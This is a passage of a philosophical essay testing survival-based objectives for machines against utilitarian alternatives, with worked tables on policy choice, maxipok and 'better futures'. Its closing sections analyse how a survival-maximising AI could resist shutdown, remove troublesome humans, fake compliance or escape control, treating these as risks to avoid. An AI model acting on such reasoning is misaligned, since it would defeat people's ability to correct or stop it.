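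The view that value rests on survival is harder to reconcile with the case of a prisoner who dies because he refuses to sign a false confession that would have harmed nobody. Many people admire him, although his death makes no group safer. Utilitarians may find his refusal just as hard to justify, so the case counts against the survival view but doesn't support maximising total well-being.

We can test whether survival alone has value by considering a permanent coma. Ben will never be conscious again, but machines can keep his body alive for 20 years. On Ho's theory, his living mass would be sustaining itself with help, and this would benefit him in the only way that anything benefits anyone. Most people would say that it does not benefit him at all. Families sometimes want to continue treatment in such cases, but this may be because they doubt the diagnosis or feel that stopping would be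 a betrayal. Even on Nagel's view, the treatment would not benefit Ben, because Nagel located the extra value in experience, and Ben will have no more experiences.

These cases are difficult only for someone who thinks value rests on survival. Utilitarians don't deny that Carla, Ana and Ben all had to be alive for anything to go well for them.

### Where our values came from

Heylighen gives the fullest account of how values might have arisen from survival. Living things, unlike rivers or billiard balls, constantly rebuild their own parts. A cell makes its own proteins and membranes, which requires a steady supply of food and energy. If the process stops, the cell dies. Heylighen considers the difference between what helps this process and what threatens it to be the origin of good and bad.

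Natural selection then eliminated organisms that kept choosing badly. The survivors have what the psychologist Donald Campbell called "vicarious selectors", inner mechanisms that stand in for natural selection by rejecting bad choices before they prove fatal. A bitter taste, for example, makes an animal spit out a poisonous berry. Later mechanisms stand in for earlier ones in the same way. Pain makes you pull back from a thorn, and seeing a thorn bush lets you avoid the pain.

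Heylighen traces these selectors from the membranes of single cells, which let food in and keep poisons out, to hormones, emotions and social norms. They work locally and often conflict, and he stresses that organisms never add up their results into a single score. For example, we eat when we are very hungry, even if we wanted to lose weight, and remember that goal when we are less hungry.

This is a plausible sketch of where values came from. But it supports the claim that value rests on survival only if whatever explains why we have a value also makes it correct, and that assumption is false. Parents probably love their children because such love helped their ancestors to pass on their genes. A couple who adopt a baby do not pass on their genes to it, but their love for it is not a mistake. Heylighen also attributes selfishness, the desire to dominate and many wars to natural selection,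 and nobody thinks that this justifies them.

Natural selection favours organisms that leave descendants, and some of these, such as Pacific salmon, die soon after they breed. So even if the origin of our values settled what is good, having as many descendants as possible would be a better candidate than staying alive.

A satisfaction score is a proxy for well-being because the people who use it care about well-being, not the score itself. Pleasure isn't a proxy for survival in this sense, because natural selection has no goals. When someone enjoys a drink made with artificial sweetener, her sense of taste responds as if the drink had calories, but she still gets what she wanted.

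A critic of utilitarianism could instead argue that if we value pleasure only because doing so helped our ancestors, perhaps we shouldn't trust our belief that pleasure is good. This worry is serious, but it applies at least as strongly to the belief that survival is good, since natural selection would have given us that belief whether or not it was true.

Heylighen concludes that language models have "acquired preferences" but no "inherent values", because they don't rebuild themselves and would do nothing to restore the electricity if it failed. Developers and users have selected them for usefulness, which makes them more likely to flatter people than to try to dominate them. He therefore sees no reason to fear that they will want to wipe us out, or to think that they can suffer.

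Heylighen's account gives good reason to doubt that a model has an animal's drive to survive, but it doesn't rule out behaviour with the same effect. He himself describes reinforcement learning as a form of vicarious selection. If developers reward a system for finishing long tasks, which it can't do once switched off, training may select for avoiding shutdown. He replies that models choose intermediate steps that seem plausible in the light of human text, and so would reject monstrous ones. That may be true of many steps, but avoiding interruption isn't monstrous, and human text contains plenty of examples of it.

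Whether models can suffer is a separate question. Heylighen thinks feelings require a body that maintains itself and that events can harm, though not necessarily a biological one. If he is right, the happy digital minds that might replace us would need such a body as well as software. But he assumes this link between feeling and self-maintenance as part of a theory of consciousness, and other theories don't require it.

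### Wanting humanity to continue

Someone can deny that value comes from survival and still think human extinction would be bad for reasons unrelated to how much well-being it would prevent. The philosophers Samuel Scheffler and Johann Frick have both defended such views.

In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), Scheffler asks you to suppose that you will live to a normal age, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth 30 days after your death. He also considers a world where everyone is infertile, so nobody dies early but no one comes after them. He thinks that many people in either situation would lose interest in much of what they do. Cancer research would seem pointless if no future patients could benefit, and even writing novels or studying history might seem pointless too. He argues that we depend more than we realise on the expectation that other people will live after us.

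A utilitarian can count this despair as a loss of well-being for the people alive now. But if people in the infertile generation cared only about their own lives, the news would hardly trouble them. They despair because they already want the things they value to outlast them, so their despair alone can't explain why humanity's future matters.

Frick argued in 2017 that humanity has final value, as many people think a species, a language or a great work of art does. The right response to such a thing is to preserve it, not to produce as much of it as possible. Someone who loves a language wants people to go on speaking it, but needn't want the number of speakers to double. On this view, we can have a strong reason to prevent extinction but no reason to create a trillion lives barely worth living. We would also lose something if happier digital minds replaced us, as we would if a more efficient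 language replaced every other.

This view is more convincing than the claim that survival grounds all value, because it leaves friendship, pleasure and knowledge valuable in their own right. But it is less definite, since people can disagree about whether humanity is valuable in this way, or whether other species are too, and the fact that the dead can't value anything doesn't settle the matter. The comparison with a language also doesn't help us decide how much misery would be too much to justify continuing, because a language doesn't suffer when people preserve it and future generations might. Someone who values humanity for its own sake still has to decide whether it should go on if nearly all future lives would be worse than nothing.

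## Would survival be a better objective for a machine?

A designer might want a machine to pursue survival even if she denies that value depends on it. She might argue that people disagree about what well-being is and how to compare Ana's with Ben's, whereas a doctor can usually tell whether someone is alive. She would then be using survival as a proxy for well-being, because it is easy to measure and living people can mostly look after their own well-being. Pleasure and satisfied desires also seemed to be reasonable targets until we considered how a powerful machine would pursue them, so we should consider the same question for survival. The designer must first decide what to count, and the obvious candidates are years of life, the chance that humanity lasts, and the quantity of living matter.

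### Years of life

The first candidate is

L = t₁ + t₂ + … + tₙ

where each t is the number of years one person lives. Most governments record births and deaths, so a designer can work out L for the past without asking anyone how they feel. She still has to decide when a life ends. A patient in a permanent coma is alive by most legal definitions, and a ventilator can keep a heart beating after the brain has stopped working. She also has to decide whether the years of people not yet born count.

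A machine that maximised L would make Carla have the cancer treatment she refused, because six months in hospital is longer than two months at home. It would stop people climbing, swimming and driving, keep them indoors away from infections, and leave Ben's unconscious body on life support for as long as possible. If future people count, it would also look for the way to keep a human being alive that uses the fewest resources, which would probably mean sedating everyone. Hedonism led to tiny blissful minds for the same reason, although those minds would at least feel pleasure.

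Counting years doesn't avoid comparisons between people either, because someone must still choose whose life to save. Suppose a hospital has enough of a drug to cure either Ana, who is 20 and can expect 60 more years, or three 70-year-olds, who can expect 15 each. The hospital would save Ana if it counted years (60 against 45), save the other three if it counted lives, and toss a coin if it gave everyone an equal chance. It can't work out from death records which rule to use. Adding up the years assumes that a year is worth the same to each patient, which is like setting k to 1 for Ann and Ben without looking for evidence. If the designer adjusts each year for its quality, she needs a measure of well-being again.

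### The chance that humanity lasts

The second candidate ignores individuals:

S = the probability that at least N humans are alive on date T

Anyone can check on the date itself whether humanity has survived, but nobody can observe S before then. Humanity also has only one history, so nobody can count how often a policy works. Forethought's *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* cites two estimates of the risk of extinction this century: about 4% from Metaculus, a forecasting website, and 1% from a survey of people with strong forecasting records. A machine choosing between policies with survival chances of 98% and 99% would be relying on a difference smaller than the gap between those estimates. In this respect S is harder to measure than well-being, since we can at least ask people whether a programme helped them.

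The word "humans" also needs a definition. Sauchelli, in the journal *Philosophy of AI*, points out that if some AI systems could be "some of us", a future in which only they survived might not count as our extinction. A machine that counted such systems as humans could let every biological human die without lowering S.

If the designer counts only biological humans and sets N at 10,000, the machine could pick 10,000 young, healthy people, divide them among sealed shelters, and keep them away from anything dangerous. It would still have to choose whose lives to save. The remaining 8 billion people would add little to S and might reduce it, since any of them could help to release a deadly virus. Because the objective stops at date T, the machine would also have no reason to leave any food for the day after. Without a date, even small risks would accumulate until survival became very unlikely.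 At a risk of 1% per century, the chance of lasting 1,000 centuries is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%. The machine would then accept almost any hardship now for a small permanent reduction in risk.

### The amount or variety of life

Someone who thinks all life matters may prefer the third candidate, the total mass of living things. Biologists can estimate it from samples, without questionnaires. But microbes multiply within hours and can live on things that would kill a person, so a machine that maximised living mass would probably replace forests and cities with vats of microbes.

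Rewarding variety doesn't help much. A common measure is

H = –(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

where each p is the share of all organisms that belong to one species. If every species is equally common, H is the logarithm of the number of species. A reserve with 1,000 species of mammal would score 6.9, and a warehouse with a million engineered kinds of bacteria would score 13.8. The designer can require species to differ by more than a few genes, but she then has to say how much more and which differences count.

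A machine with this objective would also have to choose between lives. If a patient's infection is the last of its strain, curing her eliminates a whole kind of organism, while letting her die leaves 8 billion other humans. A doctor would cure her without hesitation because she can suffer and has plans, but H includes neither.

### A choice between three policies

All three candidates leave out how well anyone lives, and a small example shows the harm this can do. Suppose a government can choose among three policies, and a score of 0 means extinction.

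| Policy | Chance of survival | Welfare if humanity survives | Expected welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.99 | 10 | 9.9 |
| Q | 0.98 | 20 | 19.6 |
| R | 1.00 | –5 | –5 |

A machine that maximises the chance of survival picks R, although R guarantees a future worse than nothing. One that maximises expected welfare picks Q.

A defender of survival can object to valuing extinction at zero. If humanity has value for its own sake, as Frick argued, its end would be a loss beyond the welfare it prevents. Suppose extinction is worth –e instead. Expected value is then 9.9 – 0.01e for P, 19.6 – 0.02e for Q, and still –5 for R. Q remains the best policy until e reaches 970, P is best between 970 and 1,490, and R is best above that. So someone can defend P by holding that extinction is at least 97 times as bad as P's future is good. That is a strong view, but it is a value judgement that people can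 discuss, whereas the survival maximiser would choose R even if its welfare were –5,000.

### Survival first, or survival as a limit

Hou and Green's principle that survival must precede flourishing suggests a compromise in which the machine compares chances of survival first and considers welfare only to break ties. In the example, this rule still picks R. It differs from maximising survival alone only when two policies have exactly the same chance of survival, which almost never happens if the machine estimates chances to many decimal places.

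The designer could tell the machine to treat small differences in survival chances as ties, such as any gap of less than 1.5 percentage points. P and R are then tied on survival, so P beats R on welfare. Q and P are also tied, so Q beats P on welfare. But R's chance of survival is two points higher than Q's, so R beats Q. The machine now prefers Q to P, P to R and R to Q, so it has no best choice.

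Requiring a minimum probability of survival works better than maximising that probability. The machine rejects any policy that falls below the minimum, then picks the remaining policy with the highest expected welfare.

| Minimum chance of survival | Policies allowed | Policy chosen |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | P, Q and R | Q |
| 99% | P and R | P |
| 99.5% | R | R |

This rule never goes in a circle, and it lets the machine stop buying safety once there is enough. But the choice of minimum decides the result, and the strictest of these three leads straight back to R. A second limit, on how bad life may be for the survivors, would exclude R, but it requires a measure of well-being. At 99.5% no policy would then pass both limits, and the designer would have to say what happens next. (Stopping to ask people seems safer than relaxing whichever limit is cheaper to break.)

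The limit must also cover the machine's decisions as a whole. If each of 100 decisions carries an independent 1% risk of extinction, each meets a minimum survival chance of 99%, but the chance of surviving them all is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. A designer who wants a 99% chance of survival over the century has to cap the machine's total risk and make it track how much risk it has already taken.

### Keeping variables within bounds

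Heylighen reports that Ross Ashby, a pioneer of cybernetics (the study of control in animals and machines), thought achieving a goal means keeping many connected variables within acceptable limits rather than pushing one number as high as possible. The body does this with temperature and blood sugar. A machine could do it for a town by keeping food, clean air, freedom of movement and time with friends within bounds for each person. Confining everyone would break the bounds on movement and friendship, even if it made people live longer. As long as the machine can keep everyone within bounds, it doesn't need to weigh Ana's gains against Ben's.

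When the machine can't keep everyone within bounds, someone has to decide whose bounds to break, so the comparison between people returns. Choosing the variables is also much like writing an objective list, with an upper and lower limit to set for each item. If the designer tells the machine to maximise the probability that everything stays within bounds, that probability becomes another quantity with no natural stopping point. A machine that has reached 99.9% would use whatever resources remain to reach 99.99%, perhaps by preventing people from doing anything unpredictable.

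Heylighen thinks Ashby's work shows why nobody could specify a complete utility function. Just 24 variables with 10 levels each have 10²⁴ combinations, too many for any machine to evaluate one by one. But a machine that keeps variables within bounds has to deal with the same interactions. Its advantage is that it can often react instead of predicting. A thermostat doesn't have to predict the weather, because it turns on the heating when the room gets cold. This kind of feedback works well for problems that people notice in time to fix, but it doesn't protect against a first mistake that kills everyone.

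### Keeping people's options open

Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, suggest that a robot should preserve people's capacity to act. Their title refers to Isaac Asimov's fictional laws, which require robots to protect humans, obey them and preserve themselves, in that order of priority. Empowerment measures how much influence someone's actions have over what she will perceive later:

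E = max I(A; F)

Here A is what she does, F is the situation she then perceives, and I is the information each gives about the other. The maximum is over all the ways she could choose her actions. If each action has only one possible result, E is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable situations she can bring about. Someone who can reach eight different places then has 3 bits of empowerment. If the robot locks her in a room where nothing she does makes any difference, she has 0 bits, as she would if dead or in a permanent coma.

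A robot with this aim would therefore neither let a person die nor lock her up for her own safety. Salge and Polani also apply the measure to the robot's own preservation and to how it responds to a person's actions. The robot doesn't need to understand human language or customs, which is useful for machines with very different bodies. But Salge and Polani tested the idea only in simple scenarios meant to show that it could work.

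Empowerment has its own faults as something to maximise. A choice of sixteen equally miserable rooms gives a person 4 bits of empowerment, more than the 1 bit she gets from a choice between two homes she would love. People also close off options deliberately, by having children or promising to stay with someone, and a robot that maximised their options would get in the way. If Ana can lock Ben's door, her empowerment increases and his falls, so a robot serving both must decide whose options to protect. Bits measure both people's empowerment, but nothing shows that each bit matters equally to both of them. Empowerment seems more useful as a limit that stops a machine from taking away people's options without their consent, while something else guides what it does for them.

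### Bostrom's rule

Nick Bostrom's "maxipok" rule resembles maximising survival but is stricter. The rule is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe, and such a catastrophe need not involve extinction. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) gives the example of a hostile AI that keeps our species alive much as we have conserved giant pandas. A machine that maximised survival would count this as success, even though it is a failure under Bostrom's rule.

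If R's misery is permanent, the rule rejects R and picks P, which has a better chance of an acceptable future than Q. This is a large improvement, but the rule depends on a judgement about which futures are acceptable, so it can't replace a theory of what makes a future good. The rule also ignores the difference between P's 10 and Q's 20, because both are acceptable.

Forethought objects that ignoring such differences can make things worse. In its main example, terrorists with advanced biological weapons create a 1% risk of extinction. A strong world government would remove the risk but lock in more authoritarian control, making the future 5% less valuable for ever. If a future in which humanity survives without that government is worth 100, keeping things as they are has an expected value of 99. Bostrom's rule would still favour the government, which has an expected value of 95.

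To separate the two effects, let p be the chance of avoiding catastrophe and v the average value of the future if we do. The gain from switching from a baseline, 0, to a new policy, 1, is

(p₁ – p₀) × v₀ + p₁ × (v₁ – v₀)

The first part comes from a change in the risk and the second from a change in the quality of the future. The world government gains 1 from the change in risk and loses 5 from the change in quality. Switching from P to Q loses 0.1 on risk and gains 9.8 on quality, a net gain of 9.7.

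Bostrom's rule would be right if the second part hardly ever mattered, which would be so if every future we could bring about were either close to worthless or close to the best possible. Forethought calls this claim Dichotomy. One argument for it is that any decent civilisation will eventually discover what is good and do it. Forethought replies that an immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care, or avoid learning it so as not to change his mind. A richer society might also spend its surplus on mistaken ideals, such as building endless temples.

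Another argument for Dichotomy is that value has an upper limit. A future of 100 billion happy, free people seems close to ideal, and most of us wouldn't risk it for a tiny chance of something vastly bigger. We can model a limit by dividing the welfare in P and Q by some number and applying tanh, which levels off at 1. If we divide by 5, Q still wins, by 0.979 to 0.954. If we divide by 2, both futures are so near the limit that P wins, by 0.990 to 0.980. A limit supports prioritising survival only when it is low enough for an ordinary good future to come near it.

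Defenders of the rule have also argued that the effects of everything except extinction fade in time. MacAskill and Assadi (2026) answer in *Against Maxipok* that the effects of choices made soon, such as which values to build into powerful AI or how to design the first global institutions, could last. One commenter on the paper's forum version thought it a mistake to call the rule false, since Bostrom offered it as "a rule of thumb". On this view, we should ask how often it gives good advice compared with other simple rules. That is a fair defence of the rule as a guide for people choosing which problems to work on, because they can abandon it when it recommends a dictatorship, but a machine with the rule as its objective couldn't abandon it.

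### Surviving or flourishing

The philosopher William MacAskill had already questioned the priority of survival in a series of essays from 2025. MacAskill (2025), in *Introducing Better Futures*, argues that improving the future we get if we survive is "in the same ballpark of priority" as making sure that we do. MacAskill and Trammell (2025), in *The basic case for better futures*, set out the model behind this claim:

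expected value of the future = S × F

S is now the probability of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century. F, for flourishing, is the expected value of the future if we avoid that loss, expressed as a fraction of the value of the best future we could feasibly reach.

In the opening essay, published by Forethought, MacAskill puts S above 80% and F below 10%. With S at 0.8 and F at 0.1, the future is worth 0.08. Removing all the risk would raise this only to 0.10, while doubling F would raise it to 0.16. An extra percentage point of F adds 0.008, eight times as much as an extra point of S.

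The low figure for F needs a defence, since a world without poverty, disease or war sounds much better than 10%. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) argue in *No Easy Eutopia* that even a future of abundance could contain a moral catastrophe, so an excellent future is a narrow target. Today's wealthy societies give this some support, because they still disagree about whether their treatment of animals is a catastrophe. But F also depends heavily on how good we think the best future would be, so the utilitarian and her critic will disagree about F before they consider any policy. Someone who thinks the best future would contain 10⁵⁸ happy people will give a prosperous Earth a score near zero, while someone who would be content with 100 billion might give it 90%.

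A supporter of survival can also reply that the room for improvement matters less than how much our efforts would achieve. MacAskill concedes that flourishing is probably harder to improve, though he thinks fewer people are working on it. If the same money could raise S by one point or F by a tenth of a point, raising S would add 0.001 to the value of the future, and raising F would add only 0.0008. We know some ways to make a pandemic less likely. We know much less about how to improve the values of a civilisation a thousand years from now, and a machine that was confident it knew how would be alarming. These points favour spending more on survival at present, but they don't justify a machine that gives F no weight.

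### Humanity's survival and the machine's own

A machine that maximises humanity's chance of survival may also protect itself. If it estimates that chance at 99% while it is running and 98% if someone switches it off, it has a reason to resist shutdown, even without a drive of its own to stay on. Some writers have tried to use this connection for our benefit by linking the machine's existence or identity to ours.

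In *Survival Egoism* (2019), Castiglione Ferrari describes the human mind as a set of layers built on a drive to survive. Once people are safe from immediate danger, he argues, the drive extends to wealth, status and power, because each puts them further from extinction. We fear intelligent machines partly because we expect them to behave as we would. He suggests giving them the same layered structure with a different foundation, such as Asimov's laws or a concern for a group that includes all of humanity. A clever machine could get round a constraint, but it would not want to change the principle underlying all its other aims, just as we would refuse to have our own will to live removed.

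If he is right, the designers get only one attempt, because a machine that could never want to change its foundation would defend a bad definition of humanity's survival as firmly as a good one. Castiglione Ferrari explains suicide by saying that the mind can preserve its own integrity at the body's expense, so that even choosing death counts as a kind of survival. A machine with an equally loose definition of our survival could fulfil its founding principle without keeping anyone alive.

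*Superintelligence Alignment Proposal*, a forum essay, expects the opposite, that natural selection will favour machines that try to survive. It asks whether such a machine would see humanity as part of itself, in which case looking after itself would include looking after us. But the machine might still remove us if we caused trouble, as people do with their tonsils, which they also regard as part of themselves.

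It is also unclear what a machine would be preserving. *Eigenism* (Hendrycks, 2026) argues that our ideas of survival and self-interest break down for an AI that people can copy, pause, branch or merge. If a machine has a thousand copies in different places, destroying one may barely affect its survival, whereas humanity has no backup. Giving the machine the goal of surviving together with humanity therefore wouldn't make them face the same risks.

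*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) relies on incentives instead. In its theoretical model, AI systems sometimes fail, and people are more willing to restore the ones that have served them well, so being aligned with humans helps a line of AI systems to persist. As an invented example, suppose people restore 90% of aligned systems after a failure and 30% of the others, making aligned systems three times as likely to come back. If any system that people leave switched off has an 80% chance of restoring itself, the figures become 98% and 86%, and most of the advantage of being aligned disappears.

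The advantage also shrinks as AI systems multiply, because people have limited resources for restoring them. Punishing misaligned systems can help, but if people can't evaluate them accurately, very harsh penalties may favour systems that only appear to comply or that escape human control. Even if alignment persists, the degree that best helps AI systems reproduce may be too low to sustain the human population. A population of AI systems that depends entirely on people can't outlast them, but a sufficiently independent one can keep growing while human numbers fall. This is a problem for a designer who wants a machine to guard humanity, because a machine that could run shelters and power stations through a disaster without human help would also no longer need people to restore it.
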